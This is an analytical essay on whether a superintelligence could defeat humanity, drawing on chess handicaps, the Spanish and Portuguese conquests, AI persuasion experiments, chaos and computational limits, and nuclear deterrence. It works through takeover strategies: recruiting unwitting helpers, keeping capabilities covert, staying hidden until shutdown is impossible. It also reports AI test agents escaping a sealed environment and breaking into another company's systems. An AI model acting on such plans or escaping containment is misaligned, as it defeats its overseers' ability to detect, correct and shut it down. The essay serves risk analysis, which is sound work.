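Grandmasters have played several matches with a head start, at time limits that let them think properly.

| Year | Engine and grandmaster | Engine's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Rybka against Jaan Ehlvest | A pawn | Rybka won 5½–2½ |
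| 2016 | Komodo against Hikaru Nakamura | A different small one in each game, such as a pawn | Komodo won 2½–1½ |
| 2020 | Komodo against David Smerdon | A knight | Smerdon won 5–1 |

Nakamura was one of the ten best players in the world and drew three of his four games. Smerdon was well below that level and still won easily with an extra knight. A pawn is usually counted as one point, a knight as three and a queen as nine. Each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king, so a knight is about 8 percent of the army.

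Engines have since improved at this kind of game. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so when it starts a knight down it rates every move as losing. Volunteers who work on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, have trained versions for games at odds. These avoid exchanging pieces and steer toward complicated positions where a human is likely to go wrong. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, the version that starts without a knight has beaten many grandmasters, and the version that starts without a queen beats most casual players. A grandmaster's extra knight is worth much more in slow games.

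Two lessons from chess apply to other conflicts. A model of the opponent's weaknesses can help more than a better understanding of the position, and the less time people have to think, the more material the engine can give up and still win. People facing a superintelligence that thought thousands of times faster than they did would in effect be playing blitz, unless they could force events to move slowly.

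The handicaps are far smaller than the one a superintelligence would start with. An engine without its knight still has 92 percent of its material. Software in somebody else's data centre has no resources of its own, and its opponents can turn off the power. But a system in the real world could earn or steal what it needed, whereas a chess player can add material only by promoting a pawn.

Chess also differs from real conflict in that players can see every piece on both sides. Mind Matters (2021) makes this point and quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who calls games "a very, very unusual thing". Programs can still outplay people in games with hidden information or negotiation. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players make and break alliances, and finished in the top tenth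 of those who had played more than one game. But the rules of both games are fixed and known. In a real conflict, neither side has a full list of what the other can do, which helps whichever side is better at finding new moves.

People can also shut down an AI while it is still preparing to defeat them, just as a chess player can decline to play Stockfish. This may be humanity's greatest advantage, but people can use it only if they know that the AI is working against them and are still able to shut it down.

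### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

History has examples of people overcoming much larger handicaps. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small groups with modest advantages have taken over whole regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's Indian Ocean possessions from 1509 to 1515, seized the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with at most a few thousand men.

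The Europeans had steel, guns, horses or better ships, but Kokotajlo also stresses their experience. Pizarro knew that Cortés had gained control by taking a ruler hostage. Atahualpa had apparently never heard of Mexico. He came to the meeting with thousands of lightly armed attendants, and Pizarro ambushed him.

Disease accounts for part of the result in the Americas. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. In Peru, the previous emperor and his heir died before Pizarro arrived, possibly in an epidemic, and their deaths set off a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother. Albuquerque's opponents had long lived with the same diseases as the Portuguese, so disease can't explain his victories. This makes his case the most useful of the three for Kokotajlo's argument.

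Allies were at least as important, and none of these conquerors defeated a united society with only his own men. At the final siege, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. The year before, he had tried to hold the capital with a much smaller force, and its people drove him out and killed several hundred of his men. Pizarro found support among peoples the Incas had recently conquered and among the losing side in the civil war. Timoji, a local privateer, encouraged Albuquerque to attack Goa and helped him do it.

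Kokotajlo also chose his cases because the invaders won. Albuquerque himself took part in a failed attack on Calicut in 1510, lost Goa within months of first taking it, and failed to capture Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose troops had gone over to Cortés in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. The conquests show that such victories are possible, but estimating how likely they are requires counting the failed expeditions too.

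The conquests are also poor evidence about intelligence itself. Cortés's brain was no better than Moctezuma's, but he had the products of a larger pool of accumulated knowledge, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that culture matters more than brains. The conquests do show that numbers and wealth don't guarantee safety against an opponent with better tools and more experience, both of which a superintelligence might have.

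For AI, the most worrying part of the story is how the allies behaved. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés, since he helped them destroy an enemy they had fought for decades. They probably thought they were using him. A government or company that relied on a superintelligence to defeat its rivals could make the same mistake, and the system would have a large share of the world's resources on its side from the beginning.

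### Can AI win people over?

To gain allies, a system in a data centre would have to persuade people. Barak and Edelman are sceptical that intelligence helps much with this. They point out that an adult's greater intelligence is little help in talking a child out of a toy. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats a testable prediction from Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

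The largest experiments so far concern political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with one of 19 language models about political issues, and measured their agreement with a statement before and after. The version tuned most strongly for persuasion moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and those who had disagreed at first by about 26. A little over a third of a more ordinary model's effect remained after a month.

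The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Those experiments didn't show that AI was better than skilled humans, so they don't settle whether Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is right. They also measured opinions, and people usually risk nothing by agreeing with a political statement. A much stronger test would be whether AI could persuade a technician to connect a machine to the internet when the technician knew this was forbidden and could lose their job.

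A system that could talk to everyone at once might not need to be very persuasive. If it approached a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 accomplices. But the other 999,900 would have refused, and any of them could report it. A careful system would therefore choose its targets well and make requests that sounded innocent. Bostrom's scenario with the mail-order proteins requires only one helper, who doesn't have to know what the proteins are for.

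### The break-in at Hugging Face

Current systems have also shown some ability to take resources without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that two models escaped onto the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for much of the industry.

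The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible and move to contain them until the 20th.

The agents got out of an environment that a leading AI company had built to hold them, and they broke into another company's systems. The technology analyst Brian Jackson told Fortune (2026) that the incident doesn't prove AI has become an independent intelligence. That seems right, but the agents didn't need to be one to do this. They were also far below superintelligence, since the same models couldn't have outperformed a whole research field in virtually every domain. The incident is direct evidence against the idea that an AI can act in the world only after people have decided to give it access.

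The attack is also evidence about the option of refusing to play, which here meant shutting the agents down. OpenAI could have done that at any time, but it took nine days from the start of the attack to establish that the agents were behind it. The victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew where it had come from. A system that better understood how investigators work might have stayed hidden for longer.

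Breaking in is only a first step, however. To gain lasting power, a system would have had to keep copies of itself running on computers that its owners couldn't find or disconnect. It would also have had to pay for those computers or keep stealing capacity, while the people who had just discovered the break-in were searching for it.

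## What could no intelligence predict or compute?

To keep stolen copies of itself running, a system would have to predict where investigators would look for them. Most plans for gaining power depend on predictions like this, and extra intelligence helps surprisingly little with some predictions.

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. He wrote that it would see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no superintelligence could come close to this, however fast it thought. A superintelligence couldn't outdo humans at tasks that are too easy, like tic-tac-toe, or at tasks so hard that nothing could do them well. They think long-range prediction of chaotic systems is too hard in this way. In a chaotic system, small differences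 in the starting state grow exponentially, so any forecast fails after a limited time.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Their organisation, AI Impacts, demonstrates this with a simplified pinball machine. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand 5 centimetres apart on a flat, frictionless board. The player launches a ball between them and wants it to bounce there as long as possible.

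Suppose the ball arrives at a disk of radius R a small distance d off course. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits a surface tilted at least d/R away from the expected angle, and the reflection doubles this difference. While the ball travels the distance L to the next disk, its path drifts from the predicted one by at least 2Ld/R. With R at 2 centimetres and L at 5, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, which is enough for a ball aimed at the centre of a disk to miss it.

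If the first error is e, the number of bounces before it reaches a size D is

N = log(D/e) / log 5.

A camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre therefore allows a useful forecast of about three bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds log(1,000,000)/log 5, or 8.6 bounces. In other chaotic systems where errors grow at a steady rate, each tenfold gain in precision likewise extends the forecast by the same amount of time.

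AI Impacts attributes the atomic limit to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, but the principle allows finer precision than that for something as heavy as a pinball. By a rough calculation, it would allow a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, although the atoms in the ball and disks jiggle by far more than that. This ten-million-fold gain in precision would make only ten more bounces predictable, so the conclusion barely changes.

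### The weather in two weeks' time

Weather forecasts have improved for decades, but Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts more than about ten days ahead are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the season. The improvement has been roughly linear while computing power has grown exponentially, which would make sense if forecasts improve with the logarithm of computing power.

The classical limit for weather forecasts is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error that starts at an eighth of its maximum size reaches the maximum in 15 days. Studies with better models have put the limit between 15 and just over 20 days.

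The atmosphere may be even harder to predict than pinball. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so smaller errors also grow faster. Suppose an error in the large-scale pattern takes a week to ruin a forecast, an error half as wide takes an extra half-week, one a quarter as wide takes another quarter-week, and so on. The forecast then fails within two weeks, however small the first error is. Meteorologists call this limit the real butterfly effect. If it holds, better measurements eventually add almost no time to the forecast.

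Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, two for each day. Then they compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measurements of the atmosphere, and cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful for nearly four weeks.

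The method needs to know the weather it is supposed to predict, so these were not forecasts in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find the improved starting conditions in real time. A superintelligence would have the same problem. It could adjust its estimate of today's atmosphere to fit past observations, but weather services already do that.

The adjustments may also have corrected faults in GraphCast instead of errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) tested this further by leaving the starting conditions alone and adjusting about 90,000 numbers inside GraphCast, a quarter of one percent of the model, until its forecast fitted the known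 weather. The ten-day forecasts improved about as much as before. Vonich and Hakim now doubt that their earlier result shows a longer natural limit, since some of the gain may come from fitting the model to one stretch of weather.

Even if the limit turned out to be 30 days, next year's weather would remain unpredictable. But AI weather models also show that claims of impossibility can be wrong. According to one published estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models train on about 40 years of records and often beat forecasts based on physics.

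*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this success largely to training data that contain few of the small, fast motions where errors grow quickest. The models therefore learn the average effect of those motions without following each one. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time, and so has to follow faster changes, gives them for only 2.0 days. The estimate of 10³⁰ years assumed a cruder method, which searches the records for a past day almost identical to today.

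### Can anyone predict what people will do?

People are harder to measure than the atmosphere, and nobody has equations that describe their behavior. The best-known test of how well researchers can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a survey of more than 4,000 American families. As *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) recounts, 160 teams received data on each child from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home.

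Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the challenge, published the results in 2020. The best entries explained only about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables, but a simple model using four did almost as well. Some of the outcomes were also rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives an eviction rate of 6 percent in the data the teams trained on, so a forecaster could have been right 94 percent of the time by predicting that nobody would be evicted.

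*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) similarly found that, across hundreds of life outcomes, machine learning added little to a simple procedure.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the survey. They combined the interviews with a standard method that divides prediction error into two parts. One part arises because an algorithm has learned from too few examples, and more data or a better algorithm can reduce it. The other would remain even with the best possible prediction rule, because the data don't contain everything that affects the outcome. For example, a survey at age nine can't record a car accident at age twelve. They therefore expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable, even with complex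 algorithms and large datasets.

A superintelligence that could read people's messages and bank records would have much more information about them than a survey provides. It would probably predict many lives better than the 160 teams did, but it would still lack data on accidents that hadn't happened yet.

AI has done far better at forecasting public events, such as elections and new laws. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters still beat AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI may have overtaken them sooner. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI was level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters. On 5 September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some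 of the best human forecasters*.

In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies cautions that "level" here means statistically indistinguishable, and that tournaments are not strict head-to-head tests. He thinks the systems' main advantage is thoroughness. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

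How much further AI forecasters can improve depends on how much of the remaining error is pure chance. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study of sports and film revenues in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 percent. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks humans may already be near the limit. Alexander answers that sports leagues deliberately keep their games hard to predict, using salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams. He gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast far better than the best humans.

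Alexander's doubts about sports as evidence are reasonable, and some evidence suggests that skill can extend how far ahead people can forecast. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. If human affairs were mostly chaotic over a few months, superforecasters couldn't have had such a large advantage.

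An agent with a plan needs to know what will happen if it acts, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts there thought in late 2026 that AI was still behind the best humans on such questions. This weakness may not last, but it makes a tournament win poor evidence that a system could plan a campaign.

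Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos might protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if the brain amplifies tiny differences in their activity, some human decisions may be unpredictable in principle. Nobody knows how much this affects behaviour. Chaos would make it harder to control one person precisely for years, but a manipulator rarely needs to do that. For example, most people offered a large sum to run an innocent-sounding errand will respond in one of a few ways, and a system can prepare for each.

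### Problems that are too hard to compute

Some questions are hard even for someone with perfect information. A salesman who has to visit 20 towns and return to the first can choose between about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and each extra town multiplies the number. Finding the shortest trip is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem quickly, though nobody has proved it.

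If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a billion times faster can handle only about 30 more items in the same time, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. But this doubling applies to the worst cases. In 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing and proved it was the shortest. Delivery companies are usually content with a route a few percent longer than the best, which is much easier to find.

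The worst cases matter most when people create them deliberately, as in encryption. A common cipher has 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. Even if a computer used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase one bit for each attempt, trying half the keys would take the Sun's entire output for about 10²² years. Nobody has proved that there is no mathematical shortcut, so a superintelligence might find one. It might also steal the key or bribe someone who has it.

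Other problems have no general solution on any computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then runs forever if the tester predicts it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts it will run forever. The tester would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

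Turing's proof doesn't rule out answering most practical questions about programs. Programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and they can write programs in a style that makes this easy. A superintelligence couldn't check every program that anyone might write, but it could build its own software from parts it knew how to check.

Genewein and colleagues describe an agent called AIXI, the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the best expected results. No method of prediction makes fewer mistakes than AIXI's when averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would involve solving Turing's problem. Even AIXI would guess a fair coin toss correctly only half the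 time.

### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues include chaos and computation in a table of six fundamental limits on superintelligence. The version below keeps their six categories and adds examples of what is still possible under each limit.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals faster than light, unlimited memory in a small space | Computers far better than today's |
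| Real time | Knowing the result of a slow experiment early, if no simulation is good enough | Choosing better experiments and running them side by side |
| Physical manipulation | Making every imaginable arrangement of matter, or making anything instantly | Many machines nobody has built yet |
| Ignorance and imprecise measurement | Detailed long-range forecasts of chaotic systems | Forecasts of averages, corrections along the way |
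| Complexity theory | Fast solutions to every case of the hardest problems, if most experts are right | Good solutions to many cases that come up in practice |
| Logic | A test that works for every program, a proof of every mathematical truth | Tests and proofs for particular cases |

Limits this general rarely determine whether a particular feat is possible, as Genewein and colleagues concede. One of their examples is restoring the climate and the variety of species to their pre-industrial state. Chaos prevents anyone from choosing the weather in London on a given day fifty years from now, but the average temperature depends mainly on sunlight and greenhouse gases. Removing those gases takes energy and machinery. Bringing back lost species depends on whether their DNA survives, which none of the six limits determines.

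### Steering what you can't predict

Critics of the argument from chaos object that it would also rule out things humans have already done. Humans live in the same chaotic world, with worse instruments and slower brains than a superintelligence would have, and they have still built cities and landed on the Moon. Chaos would keep a superintelligence near the human level only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, which seems unlikely while science is still making progress.

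Pinball is a counterexample to AI Impacts' broader claim that an agent cannot plan a strategy that works consistently if it cannot predict what will happen. As AI Impacts also explains, skilled players do perform consistently. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. This keeps the ball away from the disks, so players don't have to predict where it would go among them, and the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit their score.

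Another option is to make the system itself predictable. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down normally falls at the slightest touch, but if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough, it stays upright and recovers from small pushes. For a 20-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves one centimetre above and below its midpoint, about 32 shakes per second are enough. The motor works without sensors or predictions. Circuits in computer chips also suppress small errors, by pushing a slightly wrong voltage back to a clean zero or one before the error can grow.

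Feedback does the same for systems that can't be redesigned. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce, using the camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. The error would grow to half a millimetre before each correction, then shrink again, and the player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely. This player would do far better than one who launched the ball with atomic precision and then had to leave it alone.

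Sensitivity can even be useful to an agent with a good model. In the 1980s NASA used very little fuel to send its ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet. The spacecraft's path near the Earth and Moon was so sensitive that small pushes at the right moments had large effects. Engineers could plan those pushes because they could calculate the orbit well in advance. Nobody can steer a hurricane this way yet, since finding the right push would require forecasting its effects.

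These replies refute the claim that chaos keeps a superintelligence near the human level. But control also requires a way to act on the system. The pinball player has to be able to touch the ball, and the pendulum needs a motor. A system in somebody else's data centre has few ways to act on the world, and each correction it makes is another chance for someone to notice it. Feedback therefore helps most once an agent already has some power. Unlike pendulums, people can also work out that somebody is steering them and resist.

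### Which plans does chaos rule out?

Chaos rules out plans that depend on specific distant events and leave no room for correction. A superintelligence couldn't set a date eight months ahead for an attack that needs a storm, unless the attack could wait for one. Nor could it send one carefully worded email today and count on a chain of a hundred accidents to put a chosen candidate in office in twenty years. It also couldn't base a plan on knowing which of today's nine-year-olds will be guarding a certain building in 2045.

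Most of the plans that worry people aren't like this. Breaking into a computer takes hours or days, and the attacker sees at each step whether it has worked. A plan can also rely on averages, so a system that needs one accomplice doesn't have to know in advance who will agree. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when the details aren't, but that in more complicated systems the statistics can change unpredictably too. A war or a financial panic may be one of these more complicated systems, so a plan that involved one would need several fallback options.

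The hardest case for a superintelligence is a plan it can try only once. If people would shut it down after a failed first move, it can't use feedback to correct that move, so success depends on how well it predicted their response. It can reduce the risk by rehearsing in simulation or by starting with steps that would look innocent if they failed. It can also wait until it has more control, if it expects to remain undiscovered.

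Opponents can make prediction harder on purpose. A person who picks rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die will win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third on average, no matter how intelligent the other player is. Security guards can do the same by rolling dice to choose when they make their rounds. This works against a thief who has to guess when the corridor will be empty, but not against one who has broken into the cameras and can see where the guards are.

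## Could it overcome states with armies and nuclear weapons?

Governments have armies, intelligence services and, in nine countries, nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that wanted something governments were determined to refuse would have to defeat these forces, take them over, or stay hidden until they could no longer hurt it. Most research on the subject is about whether a state with a superintelligence could dominate states without one. The findings apply only partly to an AI acting for itself, which would start without an army but would also be harder to threaten.

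### What makes an advantage decisive?

Bostrom calls a lead decisive if it is large enough for world domination, but he doesn't say what the lead has to achieve to qualify. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a more exact test. An actor must be able, on its own, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to improve its own, and it must plausibly be willing to do so. It wouldn't have to occupy any foreign capital, because its lead would grow until resistance was hopeless.

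Overcoming states with armies and nuclear weapons is harder than winning a battle. The actor has to prevent its rivals from retaliating or be able to withstand retaliation. It then has to keep their research stopped for as long as they could restart it. A surprise attack on a rival's data centres might delay its research by a few years, but the rival would rebuild them unless someone stayed to prevent it.

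Bostrom treats the willingness to use an advantage as separate from the advantage itself. Pimpale counts it as part of the advantage, since a weapon can't be decisive if its owner would never use it. Whether a weapon is decisive therefore depends on who has it. A terrorist group might release a disease that killed nearly everyone, but a democracy wouldn't. An AI that didn't care about people would have no moral objection to releasing one, but it would have a practical reason not to as long as it needed human workers.

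Pimpale also divides ways of gaining an advantage into public and covert. A public capability, such as a nuclear arsenal, still works when opponents know about it, so its owner can often get its way by threats alone. A covert capability, such as a secret swarm of drones, works only while nobody knows it exists. Its owner can't threaten anyone with it and can benefit from it only by using it, which makes covert capabilities more likely to cause harm.

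A system in someone else's data centre would have to begin with covert capabilities, because its opponents could switch it off as soon as they learned what it was doing. To stay in power it would also need public ones, since ruling people depends heavily on threats they believe. Revealing its capabilities would be dangerous for the system, because its opponents would then know they had an enemy and might still be able to act.

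### The Gulf War and the nuclear monopoly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* to illustrate the advantage of a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

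Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would give about the same military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

But the coalition's lead consisted of equipment it already owned and crews who had trained on it for years. It spent five months moving them into position and more than five weeks bombing before the ground war began. A two-year lead in designs would be worth much less until factories had turned them into weapons. Stephen Biddle also argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone can't explain the result, because the Iraqis made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, that the coalition's better weapons let it exploit. A superintelligence might be good at finding such mistakes. Even so, Perry World House's *International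 Security and Artificial General Intelligence* cautions that the easiest route through prepared defences would still be "far from free".

The coalition's advantage only partly passes Pimpale's test. United Nations inspectors dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after the war, which comes close to halting a rival's development. But this took years of inspections, sanctions and air patrols, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power throughout. The United States removed him in 2003 with a three-week invasion, then faced an insurgency that lasted for years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

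The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent for one state having a weapon that nobody else has. Pimpale extends the period of advantage into the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had few ways to deliver its bombs. Several senior American officers argued for a "preventive war" while the advantage lasted. Eisenhower rejected the idea because of the number of people it would kill.

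The American nuclear advantage may not have been decisive in its early years, though people often describe it as a decisive advantage that the United States chose not to use. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe. The monopoly didn't deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. By 1953 the American arsenal had grown to more than a thousand weapons, so from then on restraint explains more of why the United States didn't use its advantage.

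An AI might not share that restraint, so we can infer little from the monopoly about what a superintelligence would choose to do. The early shortage of bombs is more relevant. Even weapons that no opponent can match give their owner little control over a large country until the owner has enough of them and can deliver them.

### Could AI find every submarine?

A state has a second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In the conventional theory, this ability limits what even a much stronger rival can demand. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to remove this limit soon. They explained their reasons at length in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

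An attacker could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could instead cut the links between the rival's leaders and their forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months in an ocean of tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor, and fleets of underwater drones might follow a submarine once it was found. But the drones have limited endurance, some would have to operate in hostile waters, and the defender could use decoys. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack.

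Mobile missile launchers, which are large trucks, look more vulnerable. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and finding a known type of vehicle in them is the kind of task AI does well. But the defender also has cheap countermeasures here, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster. A country doesn't need AI as good as its rival's to use these.

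The attacker's main difficulty is having to succeed everywhere at the same time. Suppose the defender has 10 submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the road, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 with probability 0.99¹¹⁰, or about one time in three. For a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, its chance of missing each target would have to be no more than about 1 in 11,000.

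In practice the chances wouldn't be independent. A method that found one submarine might find them all, but a single trick by the defender could defeat it everywhere. The attacker couldn't test the method on the whole enemy fleet to find out which would happen. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To act on that claim, the president would have to trust that the AI had seen through every decoy.

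Command systems are harder to assess, because nobody outside a few governments knows how vulnerable they are. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground. Breaking into the networks might delay retaliation without preventing it. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister in case an attack destroys the government, and the Soviet Union built a system to order retaliation if its leaders were dead.

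Missile defence has about half an hour to stop warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner is more optimistic, and cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

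AI might also produce weapons that nobody has foreseen. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony that Jim Mitre gave to the US Senate in March 2025, lists the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" as the first of the five problems. RAND is a research organisation that helped develop American nuclear strategy. The testimony's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim couldn't respond with one of its own. That would give the attacker a great advantage, but the victim would still have nuclear-armed submarines at sea.

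### What if the attacker's costs collapsed?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that most of these obstacles come down to cost. Satellites could watch the oceans and roads continuously, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the missiles that survived a first strike, but both have always been too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI, while its rivals' costs stay the same.

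Pimpale bases the estimate on the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, about 21 percent on administration and sales, and 31 to 51 percent on the direct costs of what they sell. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work for free, the direct costs would remain, so total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut the direct costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks AI could make components much cheaper, since a satellite's star tracker may sell for $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand.

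His example of missile defence needs an even larger reduction, with the price of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. After a tenfold drop, an interceptor would cost $1 million, as much as the missile it had to stop, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. Automated factories might achieve the rest of the reduction, but rivals would see them being built.

Pimpale replies that seeing them might not help, because a country that built more silos in response could spend more on each one than its rival spent to defeat it. He also notes that more accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, so a disarming attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, which would weaken one of the main reasons leaders have had for restraint. His longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, limits the danger to attacks by the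 United States and China, and adds that alliances could force an attacker to disarm several countries at once.

The two sides agree on more than it first seems. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human level to above it in weeks or months, could change their conclusion. They also point out that a rival could see a missile shield but not better analysis of existing satellite images. So an attacker could gain part of what it needed in secret, but building the interceptors and ocean sensors would give the defender years to respond, unless machines could build them very quickly.

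After a complete disarming strike, the attacker would still have to rule the country. The United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan to opponents with far worse technology. North Korea resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose economies together are about a thousand times larger than its own. These cases show that people will endure a great deal to avoid foreign control. They are weaker evidence about resistance to a superintelligence that could watch everyone and would never have to withdraw its forces.

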